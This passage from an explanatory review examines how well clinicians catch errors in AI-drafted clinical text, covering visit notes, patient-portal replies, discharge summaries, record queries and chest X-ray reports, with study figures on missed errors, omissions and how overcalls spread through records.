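A buyer cannot rank products by the error rates that vendors publish. If one vendor reports 9% and another 35%, the entire difference may come from the review standard, as it did for the two judges at Augnito. The buyer needs to know what counted as an error, who decided, and whether the rate is for sentences, claims or notes. For example, according to Fox and colleagues, one vendor's published rate of 90.2% for captured information counts only major or critical gaps as defects, which a buyer could not tell from the number alone.

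Testing products on the same consultations with the same standard is better, but it may still not produce a ranking. In the census, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, and Scribes B and C changed places. Scribe A had the lowest share both times, but it received transcripts while the others received audio. Small samples also make products hard to rank. With 115 notes and an estimate of 27.8%, the true figure could plausibly lie between 20.5% and 36.6%, so a test of that size cannot separate two products that are ten points apart.

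It would therefore make sense for a hospital to ask for both a strict and a lenient count of errors in the same notes. The strict count gives a minimum that few people would dispute, while the lenient count indicates how much correcting the clinicians will have to do. The hospital also needs a separate count of clinically significant errors. Its own clinicians need to agree in advance on what is significant, because the people who assigned the published grades do not agree with one another.

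The clinician who signs the note can use the census without choosing a standard. The clearest errors it recorded are concentrated in a few places, and she can check several of them against her memory of the visit. She knows whether she examined the patient and what diagnosis she gave. She can also check whether the draft lists a test as done when she only proposed it. The panel upheld errors of this type in all three products, and nearly all of them counted as critical under the study's separate clinical rubric. Allergies and doses are worth comparing with the record or the recording.

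Missing facts remain the hardest errors to check for, and a companion study by the same team found that LLM judges are also weak at detecting them. A clinician can counter this by recalling the main points of the visit before reading the draft and comparing the two. That advice is reasonable but untested, and none of these studies planted errors in notes and counted how many a clinician caught before signing.

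## Draft replies to patients: do physicians catch the errors?

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website or app connected to their medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose by 157% with the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Clinicians often answer after hours. Some health systems now have an LLM draft the replies. The draft appears with the patient's message, and the clinician can edit and send it or write her own reply. She signs off on the reply by sending it. A patient may act on a wrong reply the same evening, whereas an error in a visit note may stay in the record until another clinician reads it.

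In an early safety test published in 2024, six radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group whose researchers ran the test, reports that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing and 7% were unsafe if left unedited. The 7% is mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is an old model. It also describes the drafts before review, so the harm depends on how many of the unsafe ones physicians correct.

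Joshua Biro and colleagues at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested whether physicians catch errors planted in draft replies to patients, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025.

### Four errors in 18 drafts

Twenty practicing primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, editing them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

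- One draft misspelled the name of a medication. Some drug names differ by only a few letters (hydroxyzine relieves itching, hydralazine lowers blood pressure), so a patient who looks up or asks for a misspelled drug could end up with the wrong one.
- Another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A patient who followed it could miss a dose or get one at the wrong time.
- In a third message, the patient had urgent signs of a possible blood clot, which the draft failed to recognize. A clot in a leg vein can break loose and block an artery in the lungs, which can be fatal, so the patient needs an examination that day.
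- The last message concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, and the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. In ketoacidosis, the body lacks insulin and burns fat instead of sugar, which makes the blood acidic. The child may vomit and have stomach pain, as with a virus, but needs insulin and fluids in hospital and can die without them.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error in the AI-drafted replies, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates gives the range as 13 to 15. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the four erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

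Medical Economics adds that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine of them, sent the erroneous drafts unedited. If 13 to 15 missed a given error, then four to eight edited the draft but left the error in place. A count of edits would therefore overstate how carefully these physicians reviewed the drafts.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Since only one physician had caught every error, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient a reply containing an error. A hospital therefore can't tell from a survey of its clinicians whether they are catching such a tool's mistakes.

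### Wrong statements and omissions

One draft gave the wrong drug name, and another gave wrong vaccination guidance. The errors in the other two were mainly omissions, because neither draft warned the patient to seek urgent care, though the ketoacidosis draft also implied a wrong diagnosis.

Omissions should be harder to catch than wrong statements, as *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, also suggests. The simulation supports this only weakly. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the absence of a ketoacidosis warning. If the average physician missed two thirds of the four errors, an average of about 13 physicians missed each of the other three, including the blood clot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) likewise reports that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, between a quarter and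 a third of each.

But there were only two errors of each type, and the types differed in severity. The omissions concerned emergencies that every primary care physician learns to recognize, while the wrong statements concerned a spelling and a recommendation that keeps changing. More physicians might have missed a less urgent omission, such as a forgotten blood test.

The physicians could also see the warning signs in the patient's message, whereas a clinician signing a visit note from memory has no source to check. Conditions in the simulation were therefore fairly favorable for catching omissions, and most physicians still missed them.

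### Twenty physicians and no comparison group

With so few physicians, the rates are imprecise. If seven of 20 catch an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. For five of 20, the range is 11% to 47%. These ranges overlap too much to rank the four errors by difficulty. Even at 57%, more than four in ten physicians would miss the error.

A bigger problem is that all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, with no comparison group answering the same messages unaided. Some physicians might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach virus or given outdated vaccination advice even without a draft, so nobody can tell how many of the misses the drafts caused.

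*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* shows why such a comparison matters. An audit found six omissions in 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, but of the 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases, 21 omitted the same item. A reader who saw only the drafts might have blamed the software for omissions that physicians also made in most of their own notes. The researchers concluded that the missing items were probably not very important, unlike ketoacidosis.

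The miss rate in a real inbox could be higher or lower than the two thirds in Biro's study. Physicians may have missed more errors than they would in practice because the patients were fictitious, so a careless reply could not hurt anyone, and the physicians had no history with them that might have raised a suspicion. They may also have caught more than usual, because researchers would look at their edits and because errors in more than one draft in five could have made them more alert.

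The simulation shows that physicians can approve dangerous drafts in large numbers while believing the drafts are safe. The researchers recorded what the physicians sent and what they said afterwards, but not what they were thinking as they read, so any explanation for these approvals is an interpretation.

### How a wrong draft gets through

A physician who answers the message about the sick child from scratch has to ask herself what might be wrong with the child before she can write anything. If she is given a draft, she can start by asking whether it is a good reply. The draft may be good advice about a stomach virus, so she may find nothing to correct and send it without considering another diagnosis. Psychologists call this influence of a first answer anchoring. Biro and colleagues use related terms, including confirmation bias, which here means assuming that the draft agrees with one's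 own view, and functional fixedness, which means failing to see alternatives once a plausible answer is available.

Other studies provide some evidence of anchoring. Hu and colleagues report that in the GPT-4 test, physicians' replies became more alike when they worked from drafts, as would be expected if the drafts shaped what they wrote. Stronger evidence comes from a mammogram experiment, in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of images correctly, but only 46% when a suggestion presented as coming from AI was wrong. Those suggestions were categories rather than written text. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that describes the experiment, calls it plausible that fluent, assured text makes such reliance worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

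A physician who suspects an error may have to look outside the patient's message to confirm it. The message doesn't include the current vaccination schedule, and the right drug name is in the medication list. In a real inbox, whether a patient should continue her usual dose could depend on a kidney test from last week, and a draft telling her to continue it would read the same whether or not the test supported that advice. But missing information can't explain all four failures, since the signs of the clot and the ketoacidosis were in the messages.

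Hospitals offer drafts to save physicians time, but checking a draft against the record takes time too. A physician who checks every statement may spend longer than she would have spent writing a two-sentence reply herself. Physicians who answer messages between appointments or late in the evening have a strong reason to skip the check when the text seems right. Biro and colleagues mention workload and burnout as possible causes of missed errors, but the physicians in their study all did the same task under the same conditions, so the study can't show how much time pressure contributed.

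The researchers also suggest that seeing mostly good drafts in the simulation "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a decline in attention during long monitoring. In practice, the runs of good drafts would be longer. If 7% of drafts were unsafe and appeared at random, a physician would have a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of reviewing ten in a row without seeing an unsafe one. If 1% were unsafe, the chance would be 90%.

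Better models may therefore make each remaining error harder to catch. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. On a five-point scale, drafts from Epic's built-in tool averaged 2.95, while drafts from two institution-managed systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to need much less editing. Fewer errors are worth having even if reviewers relax. But the study measured neither editing time nor patient outcomes and did not establish clinical safety, so drafts that seemed to need no editing could still have needed it.

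### What clinicians do with drafts in practice

Clinicians answering real patient messages mostly don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzes the audit logs of 75 health care professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The logs record each action in the electronic record, including whether someone started from the draft or from a blank reply. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the model.

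The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so clinicians had to look past a lot of text that nobody needed. When they used a draft, the median response took 331 seconds, compared with 355 without one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. That frees little time for checking anything. If a clinician sees 100 drafts and uses 19, saving 24 seconds on each, she saves less than eight minutes in total, and she loses all of it if she spends six seconds glancing at each of the other 81. This estimate is rough because clinicians chose which drafts to use and may have chosen the easy messages.

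Earlier pilots had similar results. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found a 20% usage rate at Stanford. The time clinicians spent reading and replying did not change, but they reported a lighter task load. In San Diego, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, found that physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and that their replies were longer.

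Low use of the drafts may be good for safety if clinicians reject the worst ones, though it is disappointing for a hospital that bought the tool to save time. An automated checker described in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians had used, against a comparison figure of 0.69. Some of these errors were stylistic, such as a lack of empathy. Clinicians may have recognized and avoided bad drafts, or simple messages may have led to drafts that were both more accurate and more convenient to use.

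Clinicians in live pilots also seem to edit more than the physicians in the simulation did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports a near-universal need to edit drafts before sending them. Hu and colleagues note that clinicians in one pilot used 17.5% of all drafts, and only 2.6% of all drafts with little or no editing. Roughly one in seven of the drafts they used therefore went out nearly as written, compared with more than one in three of the erroneous drafts in the simulation. This is somewhat reassuring, but the pilots did not plant errors, so they can't show how many errors the edits removed.

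### How much editing a draft would need

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, collected 146,000 primary care conversations from a rural health system and compared model drafts for a test sample with replies that clinicians had written themselves. The analysis was an offline estimate, and the hospital network did not allow the models to be used on live messages. Dartmouth's news story about the work, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the mistaken impression that the portal was already using AI drafts.

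The team measured two shares. P is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, so she could keep it. R is the share of her reply that the draft already covers, so she would not have to add it. They combined the two as

edit-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43 on 100 partly synthetic messages. To turn its draft into the reply she would have written, a clinician would have to delete about 80% of it and add more than half of what she meant to say. The model's combined score was 0.26, which the team interprets as a 26% reduction in editing. This interpretation assumes that additions and deletions take equal effort. The score is probably a poor measure of time saved, since noticing that a sentence is missing may take more thought than deleting one.

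When one clinician's reply was used as the draft for another, the score was only 0.24, so much of the estimated editing reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the model. A clinician who accepts a draft she would have written differently is therefore usually doing nothing wrong, and a reviewer can't treat every mismatch as an error.

Models without special adaptation asked about symptoms in 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians, and offered a medical assessment in 89%, compared with 34% for clinicians. This difference bears on safety. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft reply suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only improved the dietary advice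 would have accepted the assumption that the drug was causing the nausea.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts need less than 30% editing to help substantially, and says that a draft needing 75% may take more effort than writing from scratch. By that measure, the drafts in this analysis would rarely save time if clinicians edited them into the replies they would have written themselves. They save time when clinicians accept a draft that falls short of that, but this is also when a question missing from the draft is most likely to be missing from the reply.

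### Dictated notes, where review removed most errors

Good evidence that human review can work comes from speech recognition software, an older technology that physicians have long used to dictate notes and that makes frequent errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 notes by 144 physicians with the original recordings. The share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review, which O'Kane and colleagues cite as proof that such review makes a meaningful difference.

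Professional transcriptionists edited the software's text for these notes, and then the physicians reviewed and signed it.

| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 468 | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 of 217 (14.7%) |
| After the physician's sign-off | 21 | 17 of 217 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists' review reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians' review then reduced the remainder by about half. The physicians had the harder task in one respect, because the transcriptionists had already removed the errors that were easiest to find. Still, these physicians' performance was closer to that of the physicians in Biro's simulation than the drop from 63.6% to 7.8% suggests.

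Some physicians appear to have signed their notes without reading them. Transcriptionists mark inaudible words with a blank and question marks for the physician to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three cases, the missing word was clinically significant. Physicians signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after getting them back from transcription, so some may also have forgotten what they had said.

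Speech recognition errors are often easier to spot than an LLM's because they make no sense in context. The software wrote "cereal" for "serial" and "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 d". A reader can catch such errors without the recording. When an LLM misinterprets a patient, it usually produces a sentence that fits the surrounding text.

But this doesn't explain the whole difference, since many dictation errors were just as plausible as an LLM's. The software changed Rapamune, which suppresses the immune system, to verapamil, a heart drug, and shortened a list of four allergies to one. It also inserted "no" before a mention of a blocked bile duct. The transcriptionists could check such sentences against the recording, but a physician reading only the text could not. In one error that survived every stage, the physician had said to take oxycodone, an opioid, every four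 hours as needed for pain, but the text left out "as needed for pain" and still read like a normal instruction.

Physicians can also catch fluent errors in LLM drafts. The audit of emergency discharge notes found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. One error seen by six reviewers can't outweigh the simulation's results. The error was also an invented treatment, which a physician can reject by asking whether it happened. To correct the reply about the stomach virus, a physician would have had to think of a diagnosis that the draft did not mention.

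## Summaries of hospital records: verifying what the reviewer did not witness

A doctor signing a discharge summary may lack the advantages of a physician checking a draft reply, who has the patient's message in front of her, or a clinician checking a visit note, who was in the room. The summary tells the patient's next doctors what happened in hospital, which treatment continues and what remains to be done. One clinician usually has to compile it, although many people treated the patient. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* points out that this makes it difficult for any single clinician to have complete oversight of a stay. The facts are scattered across admission notes, ward round entries, operation notes and test results, and the doctor on duty on the last day may have met the patient only that morning.

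Such a doctor can't check most of the summary from memory. She would have to compare it with the record, which the summary is meant to spare her from reading. Stanford University (2026), in an account of its own summarizing software, quotes the researcher François Grolleau on the amount of information physicians face: "It's just too much for any human to process". If so, it is too much for a doctor verifying a summary as well as for one writing it. She will probably check the parts she knows about and read the rest for plausibility.

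### What reviewers found when they read the source

The most quoted error rates for AI summaries come from an easier task than summarizing a hospital stay. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on summarizing 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Each summary was based on a single note of about 800 words, which GPT-4 condensed to about 235. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with its note. They found hallucinations in 42% of the GPT-4 summaries, clinically relevant omissions in 47% and statements that contradicted the note in 10%. A third had no errors.

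The 42% is probably higher than it would be in real use, even with that old model. The university had removed identifying details from the notes, leaving gaps that an intact record would not have, and GPT-4 often filled them with guesses. These guesses made up 15 of the 48 hallucinations. Another 11 were references to specialist follow-up that the note did not mention, an error that could happen with any record.

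An emergency physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means passing distress or inconvenience and 7 means death. The average was 0.57, but three errors scored 4 or more, meaning potential for permanent harm. In one, GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions of a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement. The omission of a concern about a Tylenol overdose scored below 4, which another physician might dispute, since an overdose can destroy the liver. The low average doesn't help a reviewer much, because she has to find the few dangerous errors among many harmless ones.

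*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 actual hospital stays of three to six days at the same university. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, another outdated model, write the narrative part of each summary. Reviewers compared it with the physician's original narrative without knowing which was which. For each stay, two hospitalists (doctors who specialize in hospital patients) checked both versions for errors against all the earlier notes.

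| Average errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The reviewers rated the generated and physician-written narratives about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference. They found the generated narratives more concise but less comprehensive. The generated narratives also contained more errors, and omissions account for about four fifths of the difference. Eleven errors had the potential to cause permanent harm, six in the generated narratives and five in the physicians', and ten of the 11 were omissions. The average error was equally harmful in both versions, but the reviewers gave the generated narratives a higher overall harm score (0.84 against 0.36), possibly because those narratives had more errors.

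The physicians' hallucinations may be true statements made from memory. A physician who treated the patient can know things that nobody wrote down, and these count as hallucinations when the summary is checked only against the notes. A doctor who signs a summary of a stay she did not witness lacks this knowledge, so she cannot add such facts or notice that they are missing.

The verification in this study would be hard to repeat on a ward. The team chose short stays partly so that reviewers would not have to read longer records. They also excluded stays with more than 31,000 tokens (word fragments) of notes because the first model available to them could not process more. That limit is roughly 23,000 words, which would take about an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. A discharging doctor is unlikely to have that much time to check a summary she could read in a minute.

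### Judging a summary without the record

Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested Epic's summarizing software, which ran on GPT-4o, inside a Dutch academic hospital's own record system. The software wrote summaries for 292 patients discharged in one week of April 2025. Two clinicians from a panel of eight rated each generated summary and its physician-written counterpart without knowing the source. The generated summaries scored slightly lower for completeness, about the same for correctness and higher for conciseness. Both raters trusted the generated version in 85.3% of cases and the physician's version in 95.5%.

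The raters reported no hallucinations, but they did not have the full records, so they could notice an invented fact only if it was implausible or conflicted with the other summary. Mehri and colleagues argue that family doctors also read summaries without the record. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the correctness scores still measure how credible the summaries seemed, and a hospital can't take them as evidence that the summaries were true.

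The same limit applies to omissions. Twenty generated summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of these lacked the clinical course, the account of how the illness developed. A reader can see that such an account is missing, but without the record has no reason to suspect that a summary has left out one abnormal blood test. The generated summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, so the generated ones could have left out many such details.

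Physicians who can open the record still report mostly omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried another Epic summarizing tool on recent patient records in San Diego. Their comments on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or wrong information five times. One summary omitted a patient's ongoing tests for a kidney transplant, although a note the software had summarized listed them. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could process only 8,192 tokens, sometimes just two notes, so a current model would avoid some of these omissions. But the counts include only what the physicians noticed. If missing information is harder to detect, as Kahl and colleagues believe, omissions outnumbered hallucinated or wrong information by even more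 than nine to one.

In a 2025 pilot at Stanford, software based on Gemini 2.5 Pro read all the signed physician notes each night and emailed a new draft summary to the attending physicians responsible for the patients' care. Physicians used some of the AI text in 219 of 384 discharges. Stanford reports that the summaries were safe and that burnout scores were lower with the tool. The safety finding is based on physicians' own reports of possible harm, and they gave feedback on only 88 of the 219 summaries they used.

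Daily drafts may make oversight easier, because a physician who reads each new one can check yesterday's events while she still remembers them, instead of checking a whole week on the last day. The software wrote 1,274 summaries for the 384 stays, more than three per stay on average, but the usage figures don't show whether the Stanford physicians read each draft as it was written.

### Grading the errors in answers from a record

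Instead of requesting a summary, clinicians can ask a model single questions about a record. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the records of 183 patients who had undergone screening, tests or treatment for breast cancer. An oncologist answered up to 21 questions per patient, such as which breast had the tumor and whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery. Several models then answered the same questions. The best was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024 that a hospital can run on its own computers. It matched the oncologist on 95.3% of 1,664 questions.

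The grading software marked the other 78 answers as wrong. The oncologist checked these against the records without seeing the reference answers and sorted them into three groups.

| Oncologist's verdict on the 78 answers | Number | Share of all 1,664 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong, clinically insignificant | 15 | 0.9% |
| Wrong, clinically significant | 48 | 2.9% |

The review therefore raised the accuracy to 96.2% but showed that three quarters of the real errors were clinically significant. In the GPT-4 experiments on visit notes, doctors graded only 44% of the hallucinations as major. The Finnish share is probably higher because the questions concerned facts that guide cancer treatment. Each patient had nine questions on average, so 48 significant errors is about one for every four patients, which is hard to see from an accuracy of 95.3%.

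The review covered only answers that the software had marked as wrong, so if the reference answer was mistaken and the model made the same mistake, nobody checked it. The team had also asked the oncologist to answer every question twice, two months apart, and dropped the 12.6% of questions on which the two answers differed. This made the reference more reliable, but it removed questions on which even an expert wavers, and a model would probably do worse on those.

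The team also asked the model each question in a second wording. In 16 cases, one wording produced the right answer and the other a clinically significant error. A clinician who asks twice could therefore catch some errors, but for at least 32 of the 48 significant errors, the other wording did not produce the right answer either.

Answers to single questions are easier to verify than a summary because each makes one claim and the clinician knows what to look up. But she has to think of the questions. If she never asks about an allergy, she will not know about it, even though no answer wrongly left it out.

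### How an error spreads after sign-off

When a doctor signs a summary that contains an error, the error becomes part of the patient's record. If a later summary repeats the error, the next doctor may check it against that record and find that the two agree.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured how often diagnostic overcalls pass from one AI-written text to the next. In an overcall, a model documents a possible diagnosis that the record does not support and that a clinician would have left out. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions that predated LLMs. In each, one model reworded a passage from a note as a control, then added a diagnosis that was absent from the record, phrased as an unresolved possibility. A second model, Gemma-4-26B, summarized the hospital course from each version. They counted the error as having spread if the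 diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the control.

The added diagnosis spread in 24.6% of cases when it often occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. This difference could be due to chance. The rates for other summarizing models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models almost always kept the word "possible" or similar wording, and at most 0.6% of the summaries presented the diagnosis as confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality did not change detectably, so a hospital that monitored only these would not have noticed the problem.

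A clinician on the team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which record each came from. He judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be overcalls, because the records gave some support to the others. Seven of the 14 had reached the later summary, and he thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care. This is one co-author's opinion on a small, selected sample, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often overcalls spread. The review does show that an error can be significant even when the text presents it as uncertain.

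Liu and colleagues explain how an overcall could arise. A patient who has had cancer keeps asking whether it has come back, and her doctor writes "local recurrence unlikely" for colleagues. A model might treat recurrence as a diagnosis the doctor is seriously considering. In a hypothetical case where this could happen, a patient who had breast cancer surgery five years ago is now in hospital with pneumonia.

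1. On the second day, a doctor examines the scar, finds nothing and writes "local recurrence unlikely".
2. On the third day, an AI tool drafts a progress note that lists "possible local recurrence" among the diagnoses to consider. Another doctor, who is concerned about the pneumonia, signs it.
3. On the sixth day, a third doctor requests a discharge summary, and the draft mentions a possible local recurrence. She looks it up, finds her colleague's signed note and approves the summary.
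4. Two weeks later, the family doctor reads about a possible recurrence with no plan to investigate it. He can't see the ward notes, so he orders an MRI scan. It shows an unclear spot in the scar tissue, and the patient has a biopsy that finds no cancer.

The third doctor verified the statement, and the family doctor would have been negligent to ignore it. The best chance to stop the error was on the third day, because the doctor who had examined the scar was still on the ward and could have explained what she meant, while every later reader had only the text.

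The overcall also stays in the record for every later summary. If each new summary had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating it, at least one of five would do so 76% of the time. But the chances are linked because the models read the same passage, so the figure could be much nearer to 25%. Liu and colleagues tested only one round, with planted errors and no doctor reviewing the text in between, so their rates don't measure how often models write overcalls in practice or how many a reviewer would remove.

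The team also tested how a buildup of correct-looking AI summaries in a record affects the next summary. When such summaries made up half of the text, the next summary scored 0.43 to 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the added text was boilerplate or snippets copied from earlier notes. The drop is modest, about half the normal variation between two runs. Human notes reworded by a model did not have this effect, so the content of the AI summaries caused the drop, not their style.

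### Links from each statement to the record

A summary is quicker to verify if each statement links to the passage in the record that supports it. Kahl and colleagues write that physicians may need workflows with access to the source data to verify AI summaries. If a summary contains 20 statements and the reviewer needs ten seconds to open each link and read the passage, she can check them all in a little over three minutes, whereas reading the whole record could take more than an hour.

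The links help more with some errors than with others. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give three examples of summaries that change the clinical meaning of a record. In the first, "possible drug reaction" becomes "drug allergy". A reviewer who follows the link will see the word "possible" and can correct the summary at once.

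In the second, the summary presents an old medication as current. The link may lead the reviewer to a genuine entry that lists the drug but not to the entry that shows it was stopped. The same thing happens with the invented cancer recurrence, where the link would lead to the signed note from the third day. To find the mistake, the reviewer would also have to read the note by the doctor who examined the patient. This would be easier if the record marked which passages a model had drafted.

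In the third example, the summary leaves out a test whose result is still pending, so the reviewer has no link to follow. The reviewer can confirm all 20 statements and still send the patient home without anyone waiting for the result.

This limits the benefit of links. In the earlier invented example of remaining harm, if links helped the reviewer find every hallucination, the total would fall only from 21 units to 16, and omissions would account for all 16.

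To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the record and check whether the summary contains what it should. A doctor can't check the whole record of a long stay this way, but she can check the parts where an omission would be dangerous, such as pending results, stopped and new medications, and allergies. The emergency study suggests adding imaging reports and specialist consultations, which GPT-4 often left out. In most record systems these are short lists or separate documents, so she can open them directly.

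Hospitals can also choose a reviewer who knows the source. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that began collecting data in Italy in May 2026. The treating physician checks AI-written discharge information against the discharge report and the discharge interview before the patient gets it. The physician records omissions separately from hallucinations and other errors, and withholds unsuitable documents. Both sources are much shorter than the record of a hospital stay. But if the discharge report contains an error from an earlier AI summary, the physician will find that the new document agrees with the report.

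## Imaging reports: a finding detector and a drafted report on the same image

Radiologists may be better placed than other clinicians to check what an AI system writes, because they can immediately open the source image and have trained for years to read such images. They also use AI both to detect findings and to draft reports on the same chest X-rays, so radiology offers the most direct comparison between the two uses.

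A finding detector is a predictive system that looks for particular abnormalities. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a new detector that marks the location of suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. A report generator is a generative system that drafts the text a radiologist would otherwise dictate or type. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two such products for chest X-rays that have received the FDA's breakthrough device designation, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same designation for another drafting tool. The designation speeds up FDA review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

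### What the radiologist has to check

Suppose a patient with heart failure has a chest X-ray after a doctor inserts a catheter into a large vein. The needle could have pierced a lung and caused a pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the chest and the lung collapses. A pneumothorax detector returns "not detected". The radiologist checks the edges and top of each lung, sees no escaped air and agrees.

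A report generator drafts this text for the same image:

> Catheter tip in the lower superior vena cava. Heart mildly enlarged. Mild pulmonary edema. Small right pleural effusion, larger than on the previous X-ray. No pneumothorax.

The superior vena cava is the large vein above the heart. Pulmonary edema is fluid in the lungs, and a pleural effusion is fluid around them.

| In the draft | What the radiologist does | What she finds |
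|---|---|---|
| Catheter tip in the lower superior vena cava | Follows the catheter to its end | Correct |
| Heart mildly enlarged | Compares the width of the heart with that of the chest | The heart is severely enlarged |
| Mild pulmonary edema | Looks for signs of fluid in both lungs | No edema |
| Small right pleural effusion | Looks at the lower corners of both lungs | The effusion is on the left |
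| Larger than on the previous X-ray | Looks for an earlier X-ray | The patient has never had one |
| No pneumothorax | Looks at the edges and top of each lung | Correct |
| (Nothing) | Searches the rest of the image | A small nodule in the left lung |

The last sentence of the draft contains the same claim as the detector's entire output. The other sentences contain about ten more claims, which she has to check in different parts of the image or outside it.

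Neither system reported the nodule. Readers know that a pneumothorax detector's result isn't evidence about nodules, but a report is supposed to mention every important finding, so they will assume that the rest of the lungs looked normal. A radiologist with only a detector still has to write the report, so she has to examine the whole image. With a draft, she could check each sentence, correct the three that contain errors and sign without looking for findings the draft omitted.

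The false edema is a typical error. *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026) describes how models rely more on their own text and less on the image as a report gets longer. An enlarged heart and pulmonary edema often occur together in heart failure, so a model that detects the first may add the second even when the X-ray shows no sign of it. A team at the University at Buffalo is trying to prevent this by generating the findings for one region at a time and comparing them with the output when that region is hidden. A finding that appears either way probably comes from language patterns, not the image. A clinician who read the draft without the X-ray would be unlikely to notice the error, because she would expect edema in this patient.

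### Which errors in a report matter

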